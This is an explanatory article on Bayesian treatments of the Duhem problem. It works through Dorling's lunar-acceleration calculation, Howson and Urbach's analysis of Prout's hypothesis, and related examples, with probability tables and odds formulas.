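# Bayesian solutions to the Duhem problem: how a failed prediction divides blame between a core hypothesis and its auxiliaries

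## Why a failed prediction does not show which assumption is wrong

The Duhem problem is how to decide what to give up when a prediction fails. It is named after Pierre Duhem (1861–1916), a French physicist and historian and philosopher of science. Scientists rarely derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone. They also need assumptions about their instruments, the test conditions and possible interference, so a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false. Bayesian solutions assign a probability to the hypothesis and to each assumption, then use the probability calculus to work out how far each probability should fall. The philosopher Jon Dorling gave an early solution of this kind in 1979, using a discrepancy in the Moon's motion. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach followed, and then Michael Strevens.

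A forecaster predicts that the air on a balcony will be below freezing at six in the morning, but at six a thermometer there reads 4 °C. The forecast or the thermometer could be wrong, and the reading alone does not show which.

T is the core hypothesis, the main claim under test, which here is that the air is below freezing. A is the auxiliary hypothesis, the further assumption she needs to derive a prediction from T, which here is that the thermometer works. A combines several assumptions (the thermometer hangs clear of the warm wall, the scale has not slipped, she has her glasses on), and it is false if any of them is false. E is the observed result, a reading above zero. T alone implies nothing about the reading, since a broken thermometer can show anything, but T and A together imply a reading below zero. E therefore refutes the conjunction "T and A", but it does not show whether T,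 A or both are false.

### Duhem's argument

Duhem made this point about physics in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of his 1906 book on the aim and structure of physical theory, and thermometers are among his examples. A chemist or physiologist who uses one accepts, usually without thinking about it, the physical theory that gives its readings a meaning. The philosophers Earman and Salmon trace the same dependence in a test of Boyle's law, which holds that the volume of a gas halves when its pressure doubles, provided the temperature stays constant. The experimenter checks the temperature with an instrument, so the prediction also assumes that the instrument is reliable.

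Duhem's main example is an experiment on polarized light, which vibrates in a single direction. Franz Neumann had assumed that these vibrations run parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a beam reflected off glass at 45 degrees should interfere with the incoming beam and produce alternating dark and light bands. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration at a point measures the brightness there. Henri Poincaré showed that Wiener's result is consistent with Neumann's assumption if the average potential energy measures brightness instead. Duhem wrote that the experiment proves there is an error somewhere among the assumptions, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". He compared the physicist to a doctor,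 who has to diagnose from the symptoms of the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take out the wheels and look at them one at a time.

Duhem first stated the idea in an 1894 article, when it was novel, according to *Holism a century ago* (Brenner, 1990). *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* (Gillies, 1995) recounts the standard illustration, which comes from astronomy. Uranus strayed from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier blamed an auxiliary, the assumed number of planets, and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. Observers found Neptune in 1846, less than one degree from the predicted position. Mercury also strayed, by about 41 seconds of arc (just over a hundredth of a degree) per century. Le Verrier tried the same remedy and postulated a planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, but no such planet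 exists. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's theory, gave a figure of about 43 seconds, within the error of the measurement. The two discrepancies looked much alike, but astronomers resolved the first by changing an auxiliary and the second by changing the main theory.

### The stronger thesis

Duhem's claim is about logic and is hard to dispute. The Quine–Duhem (or Duhem–Quine) thesis often refers to a much stronger claim, that there is no principled way to divide the blame at all. In *How to never be wrong*, a review of how people hold on to beliefs, the psychologist Gershman (2018) describes the thesis in roughly this sense, as the view that the problem has no solution.

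The American philosopher W. V. Quine, the other name in the Duhem–Quine thesis, extended Duhem's point from physics to all beliefs, including mathematics and logic. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he wrote that any statement can be "held true come what may" if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere in our beliefs. For example, someone who walks down Elm Street and sees no brick houses can keep believing they are there by blaming a hallucination. Quine also held that experience tests science as a whole. Gillies thinks this goes too far, because Adams and Le Verrier used many assumptions to calculate the orbit of Uranus, but not the assumption that bees make honey from nectar.

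Neither man held the strong thesis. Quine thought that people rightly prefer revisions that are simple and that disturb the rest of their beliefs as little as possible. Verhaegh, in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, reads him as claiming only that logic does not identify the false assumption, which leaves room for other reasonable ways of identifying it. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected that nothing guarantees a replacement for A that would reconcile T with the result, unless one may also change what words mean. For example, one could save "buttermilk is highly toxic" by using "buttermilk" to mean arsenic. Quine replied in a 1962 letter that the thesis as he had used it was "probably trivial", and a trivial thesis about logic cannot show that blame is arbitrary.

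Duhem left the decision to what he called good sense. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the theory that light consists of particles by adding one correction after another, while Augustin Fresnel kept producing experiments that favoured waves. Then Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, the reverse of what the particle theory implied, and Biot abandoned the theory. He could logically have kept defending it, but Duhem thought he would have lacked good sense if he had.

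Good sense gives scientists little guidance as a method. Duhem admitted that it is vague and that it does not become clear to everyone at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* cites Neptune and Vulcan as evidence that it offers little help, and Gillies points out that Duhem himself rejected atomism, Maxwell's electrodynamics and relativity. Quine's preferences for simplicity and conservatism are no easier to apply. He came to think that nobody knew how to measure either one, or how to weigh one against the other.

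Worrall makes a more promising suggestion in *Philosophy of Science*. If someone has independent grounds for thinking the auxiliaries more likely to be true than T, the failed prediction gives good grounds for rejecting T. Since this suggestion compares probabilities, the probability calculus can make it exact.

### Bayes' theorem

Bayesians represent a person's confidence in a claim by a number between 0 and 1. Her *prior* is her probability for the claim just before she learns the result, and her *posterior* is her probability just after. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the result on the supposition that the hypothesis is true. (The word misleads people: a hypothesis can have a high likelihood and still be very improbable.) Bayes' theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets out in several equivalent forms, connects the three:

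P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

The upright bar means "given". The denominator is the probability of the result from all sources:

P(E) = P(E | T) × P(T) + P(E | not-T) × P(not-T)

A *rival* to T is any hypothesis incompatible with it, and "not-T" covers all the rivals, including those nobody has thought of.

The theorem is easier to use with *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9, or nine to one. In this form it reads:

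P(T | E) / P(not-T | E) = [P(E | T) / P(E | not-T)] × [P(T) / P(not-T)]

The posterior odds are on the left and the prior odds at the far right. The ratio between them is the *Bayes factor*, the number by which the result multiplies the odds on T. A factor above 1 raises those odds, and a factor below 1 lowers them.

T and A are *independent* for a person if learning whether A is true would not change her probability for T. She can then multiply P(T) × P(A) to get the probability that both are true. Independence is a safe assumption in the balcony example, because the state of a thermometer has no bearing on the weather. It is less safe in science because, as Gershman points out, auxiliaries tend to be specific to a particular theory, so a person's confidence in A may depend on whether she accepts T.

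### The combinations that survive

T and A can be true or false in four combinations. Suppose the woman on the balcony assigns a prior probability of 0.9 to the forecast being right and 0.8 to the thermometer working, and treats the two as independent. Suppose too that a broken thermometer is as likely to read above zero as below, whatever the weather. Each combination then has a prior probability and gives a probability for the reading she saw.

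| Combination | Prior | Likelihood of E | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| T false, A true | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| T false, A false | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The result strikes out the top row, which held almost three quarters of her confidence. For each of the three surviving combinations she multiplies prior by likelihood. The products add up to 0.18, which is P(E), and dividing each by 0.18 gives the posteriors. T is now true in only one surviving combination, so its posterior is 0.50. A is likewise true in only one, so its posterior is 0.44. Her confidence in the forecast has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5 and her confidence in the thermometer from 0.8 to 0.44. (The two do not add up to 1, because both may be false.)

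The odds form gives the same answer. If T is true, a reading above zero requires a broken thermometer that errs upwards, which has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If T is false, the probability of the reading is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The Bayes factor is therefore one ninth, which turns odds of nine to one into even odds.

T and A were independent before the reading, but they no longer are. If she checks the thermometer against a good one and finds it accurate, the forecast is refuted. If she finds it broken, her probability for the forecast returns to 0.9, because a broken thermometer's reading carries no information about the weather. Checking the auxiliary separately is often the quickest way to resolve a Duhem problem, though the check itself depends on further auxiliaries.

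The division of blame also depends on how the thermometer would go wrong. If it hangs where a faulty thermometer always reads too warm, a reading above zero is certain whenever A is false. The likelihoods in the second and fourth rows then rise to 1, and the posteriors become 0.64 for the forecast and 0.29 for the thermometer. More of the blame falls on the thermometer because a fault would now make the reading more likely.

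Priors matter at least as much. The three people below have the same reading, thermometer and original likelihoods, and differ only in how much they trusted the forecast.

| Forecast, prior | Forecast, posterior | Thermometer, prior | Thermometer, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.07 |

The person who was undecided about frost now thinks it very unlikely, but trusts the thermometer no less than before. This fits an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, which Verhaegh discusses, in which a woman takes a pregnancy test. Sober holds that the result, whatever it is, should not change her confidence in the test's reliability. The calculation supports this if she starts out undecided and a faulty test would err equally in both directions, but not if she was already nearly sure of the answer. The person in the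 bottom row, for example, keeps her belief in frost and stops trusting the thermometer.

Gershman stresses that this kind of stubbornness need not come from motivated reasoning, because it follows from the probability calculus once the prior is strong. He also notes that the calculus treats core and auxiliary hypotheses the same way, distinguishing T from A only by their probabilities. Still, the Bayes factor on the forecast is one ninth in every row. Given independence, it depends on the thermometer and not on anyone's opinion of the forecaster, so even the most confident of the three has to divide her odds on frost by nine, from 99 to 11. Whether her initial odds of 99 were justified is a separate dispute about where priors come from.

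### Two camps on AI timelines

Arguments about how soon AI will transform the world have the same structure. The short-timeline camp expects transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, within a few years, while the long-timeline camp expects it to take decades. Neither view implies much about any particular test without an assumption about what the test measures. If a model fails at something the short-timeline camp expected it to do, they can say that the testers did not get its best performance. If a model succeeds at something the long-timeline camp thought it could not do, they can say that the answers were in its training data or that the task is unlike real work. All of these replies are logically permissible, as Biot's corrections were.

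## Dorling: when a well-supported theory survives a failed prediction

As the balcony example showed, a person who is nearly sure of a claim can keep almost all her confidence in it when a prediction fails, and scientists often do. Dorling wrote in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982) that many commentators who had read Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend took such reactions as evidence of dogmatism and looked to sociology to explain them. He thought that the probability calculus often requires these reactions. In a 1979 paper, he took a famous case from astronomy, assigned probabilities to the beliefs of a typical scientist of the time, and calculated how far the failed prediction should have shifted those beliefs.

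The paper was partly a reply to Lakatos. In his picture of science, as Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, describes it, scientists protect the "hard core" of a theory by blaming anomalies on suitable auxiliaries. Dorling's abstract, which PhilArchive reproduces, agrees with Lakatos that a refutation can have "astonishingly little effect" on a scientist's confidence in the hard core. But Dorling wanted to know when this is reasonable, and he ended up with a much narrower licence than Lakatos had given. (Hartmann (2024) doubts that Lakatos would have been impressed.)

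### The Moon's acceleration

In 1695 Edmond Halley compared ancient eclipse records with modern observations and suspected that the Moon was moving around the Earth faster than it used to. Later astronomers confirmed the effect, which is tiny but builds up over centuries. Nobody could derive it from Newton's theory until Pierre-Simon Laplace published an explanation in 1787.

Adams summarized the explanation in *On the secular variation of the moon's mean motion* (1853). The Sun's pull slightly weakens the Earth's hold on the Moon, and the average amount of weakening depends on how elongated the Earth's orbit is. That orbit has been growing rounder for many ages, so the Sun weakens the Earth's hold a little less each century, and the Moon circles closer in and faster. Laplace's figure for the acceleration matched the observed one, and astronomers counted it as a triumph for Newton's theory.

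John Couch Adams, who had earlier predicted Neptune's position, found Laplace's explanation "essentially incomplete". Part of the Sun's force acts along the Moon's path, speeding the Moon up on one stretch of its orbit and slowing it down on the next. Laplace had assumed that these two effects cancel, but Adams pointed out that they cancel exactly only if the Earth's orbit keeps its shape. Because the orbit is changing, the force just before the Moon lines up with the Sun differs slightly from the force just after, and a small remainder accumulates. When Adams included this remainder, Newton's theory yielded only about half the observed acceleration. Krajnović (2020) notes in *John Couch Adams* that Adams did not discuss what might cause the rest.

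French astronomers disputed the correction for some years, but Adams was right. The same observations that had seemed to confirm Newton's theory now conflicted with it. Dorling calls this an almost perfect controlled experiment, because the theory and the data stayed the same and only the mathematics changed. Astronomers treated the discrepancy as a minor embarrassment. If confirmations and refutations carried equal weight, it should have dismayed them about as much as Laplace's result had delighted them.

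They could do so because the prediction depended on a hidden auxiliary. Astronomers measured time by the Earth's rotation and assumed that nothing was disturbing it enough to matter. But tidal friction slows the Earth and lengthens the day. If nobody notices, the Moon travels further along its orbit in each "day" and seems to be accelerating. In the 1860s Charles Delaunay and William Ferrel independently suggested that this explained the missing half. According to Wilson (2010), in *The Hill–Brown Theory of the Moon's Motion*, the slowing was not conclusively demonstrated until 1939, some seventy years later.

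### The calculation

For Dorling, T is the part of Newtonian theory that Laplace and Adams used. A is the hypothesis that tidal friction is too weak to noticeably affect the Moon's apparent motion. In 1982 he widened A to also exclude other influences on the Earth's rotation, such as permanent winds and the expansion of the crust as mountains form. E is the observed acceleration, about twice what T and A together imply.

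In Dorling's 1979 calculation, which Mayo sets out step by step, the typical astronomer has a prior of 0.9 for T, which was solidly established, and 0.6 for A, which seemed plausible but had little direct support. Dorling treats T and A as independent. He thinks this is right for the lunar case, and that defining A carefully enough would make it right in every realistic case he had looked at.

Choosing the likelihoods takes more thought because the acceleration was already known by 1853. They have to be the values someone would assign before knowing how the observations compare with the mathematics.

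If T and A are both true, E is impossible.

If A is false, an unknown influence is acting on the Earth's rotation, and the apparent acceleration could have almost any value. Dorling assigns a probability of 1/20 to a value in the right direction and within about 10 per cent of the observed figure. He uses the same probability whether T is true or false, because knowing the correct law of gravity would not help anyone predict the size of an unmeasured influence.

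If A is true and T is false, some rival to Newton's theory has to produce the whole acceleration without help from the tides. Dorling argues that hardly any could. Most of the serious rivals in the mid-nineteenth century made force depend only on distance, and such theories give no lasting acceleration. Theories on which gravity takes time to travel do give one, but Laplace had shown that for an appealing class of these the effect would be vastly too large unless gravity travelled enormously faster than light. So Dorling assigns only 1/50 of the rivals' total probability to those that would produce an effect of about the right size. This fraction is a share of the astronomer's confidence, including any reserved for theories that nobody has yet thought of, and Dorling considers it generous. Even these rivals would have to give the right figure, so the earlier factor of 1/20 applies again,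 and the likelihood is 1/50 × 1/20, or 1/1000.

| Combination | Prior | Likelihood of E | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

The probability of T falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of A falls from 0.6 to 0.003. The astronomer loses almost no confidence in Newton's theory and becomes nearly certain that something is disturbing the Earth's rotation.

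A takes most of the blame because, if A is true, E is very unlikely under T and nearly as unlikely under the rivals. E is therefore strong evidence against A whichever theory of gravity is correct. After E, almost all the probability is in the second and fourth rows, where A is false. The ratio between these rows was nine to one before E, and it stays the same because E multiplies both by 0.05.

All these inputs are guesses about long-dead people, and Mayo objects that nothing in the calculation justifies them. Dorling accepted that the guesses are rough, but he asked that the historian choose them without looking ahead to the answer and that the general pattern hold up under other reasonable choices.

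### If Laplace had been right

The same inputs, with one change, show what the astronomer should have concluded while Laplace's calculation was still accepted. T and A then implied the observed acceleration, so the likelihood in the top row becomes 1 instead of 0. The products now add up to 0.56006, nearly all of it from the top row. The posteriors are 0.996 for T and 0.964 for A, the figures that *The Duhem Problem*, a thesis chapter on the Bayesian solutions, reports from the 1979 paper.

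Success would have raised the probability of T by about 0.1, while the failure lowered it by about 0.003. In terms of odds, success would have multiplied the odds on T by about 30, from 9 to 271, while the failure multiplied them by 0.97. At those rates, about 115 such failures would cancel one success. In a passage quoted in *The Duhem Problem*, Dorling concluded that a theory could withstand a long run of such refutations with only an occasional confirmation and still become more probable on average.

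That conclusion requires each failure in the run to involve a new auxiliary that people only moderately believed, and a result that rival theories explain no better than T does. If one rival could account for the whole series, its share of the probability would grow with every failure, and the later failures would lower T's probability far more than the first did.

### The odds formulas

In 1982 Dorling reduced the calculation to two short formulas, which showed him that he had partly misunderstood his own example. Write O(T) and O(A) for the prior odds on T and A, and O′(T) and O′(A) for the posterior odds. With T and A independent, the odds form of Bayes' theorem becomes:

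O′(T) = O(T) × [P(E | T, A) × P(A) + P(E | T, not-A) × P(not-A)] / [P(E | not-T, A) × P(A) + P(E | not-T, not-A) × P(not-A)]

The first term on top is zero, because T and A together rule E out. Let *c* be the chance of hitting the observed figure when A is false, which was 1/20. Let *r* be the share of the rivals' probability that belongs to rivals able to produce the effect while A is true, which was 1/50. The two likelihoods with A false are then both *c*, and the likelihood with A true and T false is *r* × *c*:

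O′(T) = O(T) × *c* × P(not-A) / [*r* × *c* × P(A) + *c* × P(not-A)]

Every term contains *c*, so it cancels. Dividing top and bottom by P(not-A) leaves:

O′(T) = O(T) / [1 + *r* × O(A)]

The same steps for the auxiliary give:

O′(A) = O(A) × *r* × P(not-T)

With the lunar figures, O(A) is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds on T therefore fall from 9 to 9/1.03, or about 8.74, which is a probability of 0.897. The odds on A are multiplied by 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500, so they fall from 1.5 to 0.003.

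### Why precision does not matter to a failure

The result does not depend on how precise astronomy's predictions are, although Dorling had originally thought it did. The term *c*, which measures precision, has dropped out of the formulas. If he had replaced 1/20 with 1/2, which requires only an effect of the right direction and rough size, the probability of T would still have ended at 0.897. A theory that makes only qualitative predictions can therefore survive a failure just as well.

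Precision does matter to a success. When T and A together imply E, the odds on T go up by a factor of

[1 + O(A)/*c*] / [1 + *r* × O(A)]

and here *c* stays in. With *c* at 1/20 the factor is the 30 of the Laplace calculation. With *c* at 1/2 it drops to about 4. The huge imbalance between success and failure in the lunar case therefore does owe something to the exactness of astronomy, but only because exactness makes success more impressive.

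### Why a high prior is not what saves the theory

His second correction matters more for the Duhem problem. As in the balcony example, the factor that multiplies the odds on T, here 1/[1 + *r* × O(A)], does not contain the prior for T. The 1979 example had given T a prior well above A's, which made it look as if T survived because the astronomer trusted it more. Dorling tried other priors while keeping *r* at 1/50. The first three rows below are his, and the fourth applies the same formulas to one more pair of priors.

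| T, prior | A, prior | Factor on the odds of T | T, posterior | A, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.165 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

In the second row he swapped the original priors. The astronomer is now much surer that tidal friction is negligible than that Newton's theory is right, but the probability of A still falls to 0.067, while that of T falls only from 0.6 to 0.56. Dorling expected most philosophers to find this surprising. He also thought that some real astronomers had been in roughly this position, because they doubted Newton's theory at the required accuracy and took seriously the objection that tidal friction could not be large enough. In the third row A is close to certain, and it still takes most of the blame.

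Dorling concluded that philosophers are wrong to assume that the most probable hypothesis in a refuted group will generally lose the least probability. He thought it matters far more how well the alternatives to each hypothesis explain the result. No alternative to Newton's theory could explain the acceleration if the tides were negligible, but noticeable tides could easily explain it.

A failed prediction can leave a theory's probability almost unchanged even if the theory was improbable to begin with. Suppose someone gives Newton's theory, T, a prior of only 0.2 and keeps A at 0.6. The failure lowers T from 0.2 to 0.195 and A from 0.6 to 0.023. She still blames A, the assumption about the tides, and still thinks Newton's theory is probably false. So the fact that a failed prediction barely lowers a theory's probability is not evidence for the theory.

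The prior for T does affect the posterior for A, as it did with the thermometer, and the prior for A affects the posterior for T through the product *r* × O(A). With *r* at 1/50, A needs odds of 50, a probability of about 0.98, before a failure halves the odds on T. Dorling says O(A) will seldom be much below 1, since scientists rarely rely on an auxiliary they think is probably false unless they cannot calculate anything without it. He estimated that different astronomers' probabilities for the lunar auxiliary ranged from a little below one half to about 0.99.

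The top of that range makes his claim that T is "little affected" somewhat harder to defend. A drop from 0.9 to 0.75 cuts the odds on T to a third of what they were. Dorling himself warns that probabilities near 1 make large changes look small, and he recommends watching the odds instead. In the fourth row, the odds fall by the same proportion from a lower starting point. T goes from 0.6 to 0.33, so someone who thought Newton's theory was probably true before the result should now think it is probably false. Having few rivals protects a theory well when the auxiliary is merely plausible, but much less when the auxiliary is nearly certain.

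In the lunar case, the 0.9 is the probability of T, the modest claim that Newton's theory is accurate enough for the motions of the Moon and planets. Dorling says nobody in the nineteenth century was committed to the theory at every distance and speed and for all time. He gives a parallel from electricity. Hermann von Helmholtz objected to Wilhelm Weber's theory by imagining particles that move faster than light. Weber answered that such speeds are physically impossible, and Helmholtz seems to have accepted the answer. Whether T deserves 0.6 or 0.9 depends largely on how accurate T requires Newton's theory to be.

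### Marx and Freud

Dorling thought that the physical sciences often meet the conditions for this kind of protection and that the social sciences usually do not. His main example is Karl Marx, who, as Dorling reads him, predicted that workers' living standards would fall over the long run under capitalism. They rose instead. A Marxist can blame an auxiliary hypothesis by suggesting that workers gained power within the system, that employers were kinder than expected, or that capitalists read Marx's book and changed their behavior.

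Both quantities in *r* × O(A) are now large. O(A) is high because Marx needed to be almost certain that nothing of this sort would happen, since otherwise his prediction of a revolution would not have followed either. And *r* is large because rising living standards posed no problem for the rivals to his theory. Dorling puts the probability of the result, averaged over those rivals, at about 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that a Marxist gave A a prior of 0.95. If T is true, living standards can rise only if A is false, so the result has a probability of at most 0.05. If T is false, the result has a probability close to 1. The Bayes factor is then at most about one twentieth. Someone who gave Marx's theory a prior of 0.9 should end at 0.31 or lower, whereas the astronomer who gave Newton's theory the same prior ended at 0.897.

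Sigmund Freud fares no better with his inference, from a patient's dream about white wolves, that the patient had seen his parents having sex in a particular position when he was a small child. According to Dorling, the parents denied ever having contemplated it. Freud could say that they had repressed the memory, which means giving up the auxiliary hypothesis that their report was reliable. But if Freud was wrong and the parents were reliable, one would expect them to deny it, so the likelihood that was 1/1000 in the lunar case is close to 1 here.

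The independence assumption is also harder to justify in the Freud case, because repression is part of Freud's own theory and someone who rejects the theory will probably not expect parents to repress much. Dorling suggests restating A without Freud's vocabulary. One would list the circumstances in which Freud's theory implies that people like these parents could not remember or admit such a thing, and define A as the claim that those circumstances were absent. He concedes that one can also do the calculation without assuming independence, though the formulas are messier.

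The formulas distinguish results that the rival theories can hardly explain from results that they predicted, whether the field is physics or sociology. Physics has many results of the second kind. When physicists design an experiment to decide between T and its main rival, *r* is close to 1, and Dorling agrees that the more probable hypothesis then takes less of the blame.

### The conditions Dorling set

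Someone who wanted to defend a favourite theory against all evidence might find the lunar case encouraging. Dorling tried to head this off. Near the end of the 1979 paper, in a passage that *The Duhem Problem* quotes, he wrote that he meant to attack the "cavalier attitude" to refutations that he found in Lakatos, Feyerabend and some of Kuhn's followers. He considered the attitude justified only under stringent conditions, and he named these two:

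- P(T) must be substantially greater than one half.
- No plausible rival to T can readily explain the anomalous result.

The 1982 formulas show more clearly what each condition contributes. The second keeps *r* small, which limits how far a failed prediction can lower the probability of T. The first doesn't affect the size of that drop, but it matters because a theory whose probability falls very little is still worth believing only if that probability was well above one half to begin with. The case of the near-certain auxiliary suggests a further condition, that the whole product *r* × O(A) must be small. Someone who was almost sure of A before the test cannot afterwards treat A as the obvious weak point without also becoming less confident in T.

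The second condition can also stop holding, as it did for Mercury's unexplained motion once general relativity gave the correct value. *r* was no longer small, so a discrepancy that astronomers had reasonably set aside for decades now counted heavily against Newton's theory, even though neither the theory nor the observation had changed.

### When a failed prediction confirms the theory

So far a failure has always cost T something, however little. That follows from giving E the same likelihood under T and under the rivals once A is false, which was reasonable for the Moon but is not always so. If the two likelihoods differ, the formula for T becomes:

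O′(T) = O(T) × P(E | T, not-A) / [P(E | not-T, not-A) + P(E | not-T, A) × O(A)]

The odds on T go up whenever the top of the fraction is larger than the bottom. This requires a result that contradicts the prediction but is still much easier to explain with T than without it. Dorling credits the point to Hal Caswell of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, who had applied the 1979 analysis to results in evolutionary biology and found such a case.

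The usual example is a prediction that gets the kind of effect right but its size wrong, where some overlooked disturbance could easily explain the difference. Even Marx's theory might have gained support if he had correctly predicted an unlikely revolution and got only the date wrong.

Another example is a long and delicate calculation, where A is the assumption that the calculation contains no mistakes. Dorling suggests that even after careful checking, the odds on A may be only about 9 to 1. Suppose that the measured value is near the predicted one but outside the margin of error, that a mistake would leave a gap of about this size 30 per cent of the time, and that the measured value has a probability of only 0.01 under the rival theories. (The last two numbers are invented.) If T is true, the result requires a mistake, so its probability is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If T is false, its probability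 is 0.01. The failed prediction therefore triples the odds on T.

Dorling's most striking case is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested the theory that magnetism comes from microscopic electric currents circulating inside matter. If that is right, an iron rod hanging from a thread should twist slightly when its magnetization changes. By Dorling's account, the result matched the prediction except for a factor of two. The calculation was too simple to contain a mistake, and nobody could think of a disturbance to explain the discrepancy. Physicists put it down to some unknown cause and took the experiment as strong support for the theory.

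Dorling puts the odds on A, the hypothesis that no mysterious extra cause is at work, at 1,000 to 1 or more. Rejecting A to save T therefore looks like the ad hoc rescue that critics of science complain about, and T seems to be in a far worse position than Newton's theory was. But without tiny currents there was no reason to expect a twist of anything like this size, even if a mysterious cause was at work. Dorling therefore puts the probability of the result under T's rivals at well under one in a thousand, whether A is true or false. If T is true and A is false, he takes the result to be quite likely.

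Suppose the odds on A are 1,000, the probability of the result under the rivals is 1/100,000, and its probability given T and an extra cause is 1. The denominator is then 0.00001 + 0.00001 × 1,000, or about 0.01, and the odds on T go up a hundredfold. The last of these probabilities is probably too high, since an unknown cause could have changed the figure by some factor other than two. But even if it is only 1/10, the odds on T still go up tenfold. The argument depends much more on the result's probability under the rivals. If that were one in a thousand, the gain would vanish.

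Physicists later found the extra cause in relativistic quantum mechanics, which accounts for the missing factor of two. A was false, as they had supposed, though they did not then know what was wrong with it.

A scientist still cannot design an experiment that will support her theory whatever happens. A correct prediction would have raised the odds on T even more, and Dorling points out that other results that would have lowered them must have been possible. In the magnetism case, one such result would have been a rod that did not twist at all. With the numbers above, a physicist who heard only that the prediction had failed would have had to divide her odds on T by about a thousand, while one who also heard the figure would have multiplied them by a hundred.

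## Howson and Urbach: Prout's hypothesis and the reasonable defence of a false theory

Dorling's astronomers were right about both Newton's theory and the tides. In *Scientific reasoning*, a Bayesian account of scientific method first published in 1989, Howson and Urbach (2005) applied Dorling's approach to a theory that turned out to be wrong, Prout's hypothesis about atomic weights. Lakatos had already used the hypothesis as an example of a theory that flourished despite apparent refutations.

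### Prout's whole numbers

William Prout, an English doctor interested in chemistry, proposed in 1815 that every element's atomic weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. He also suggested that hydrogen might be the material that all the other elements are made of. Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* gives the example of carbon, whose atom would on this view be 12 hydrogen atoms packed together.

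Chlorine did not fit the hypothesis. Prout calculated its weight from the density of hydrogen chloride, a gas made from equal volumes of hydrogen and chlorine. His paper, which Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* reprints with notes, gives the gas's measured density as 1.278 times that of air. Doubling this and subtracting hydrogen's density of 0.0694 gives 2.4866 for chlorine, which is 35.83 times the density of hydrogen. But Prout raised the figure for hydrogen chloride to 1.2845, which made chlorine "exactly 36 times" as heavy as hydrogen. He had decided that the measured densities of oxygen and nitrogen were slightly too low, and he assumed that this one was too low in about the same proportion. He conceded that the correction was not strictly accurate but thought it fair because the experimenters had worked in a similar way each time.

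Here T is the hypothesis that all atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. A is the assumption that the measurements were accurate and the samples pure. E is the measured atomic weight of chlorine, 35.83, which T and A together rule out. Prout kept T and gave up A.

He had good reason to doubt A. His own table includes another experimental figure for chlorine, from the Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius, which comes to 35.28 on the same scale. The two figures differ by more than half a unit, so they cannot both be accurate. Hydrogen was also so light and so hard to dry that Prout despaired of weighing it accurately and calculated its density from that of ammonia instead.

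### The chlorine calculation

Howson and Urbach use Dorling's priors, 0.9 for T and 0.6 for A. They think chemists such as Prout and his ally Thomas Thomson were fairly certain of T and more inclined than not to believe A.

Hermann (2013), in a dissertation on their book, explains the likelihoods. Many chemists who rejected T thought that atomic weights followed no pattern, so chlorine's could fall anywhere between two whole numbers. If E means a value between 35.825 and 35.835, it covers one hundredth of that gap and has a probability of 0.01. Howson and Urbach use this figure whenever T is false, whether or not A is true. If T is true and A is false, they double it to 0.02. The true weight is then a whole number, and faulty measurements should cluster around it, which makes a value fairly close to 36 more likely.

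| Combination | Prior | Likelihood of E | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 | 0.878 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.073 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.049 |

The probability of T falls only from 0.9 to 0.878, while that of A falls from 0.6 to 0.073. Howson and Urbach conclude that Prout and Thomson were rational to keep the hypothesis and adjust the measurements. They add that the exact priors do not matter much. If T starts at 0.7 instead, the posteriors are 0.65 for T and 0.21 for A, so the chemist still blames the measurements.

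The Bayes factor on T is 0.8 in both cases, the product of 2, the ratio of the two likelihoods, and 0.4, the prior probability that A is false. The choice of 2 therefore matters a good deal. If errors were equally likely to have any size up to a quarter of a unit either way, the likelihood given T and a false A would be exactly 0.02. If they followed a bell curve centred on 36, it could not exceed about 0.014, which would lower T from 0.9 to 0.83. With no clustering at all, T would fall from 0.9 to 0.78, or from 0.7 to 0.48. These differences are small enough to ignore for someone who was already convinced of Prout's hypothesis, but not for someone who only leaned towards it.

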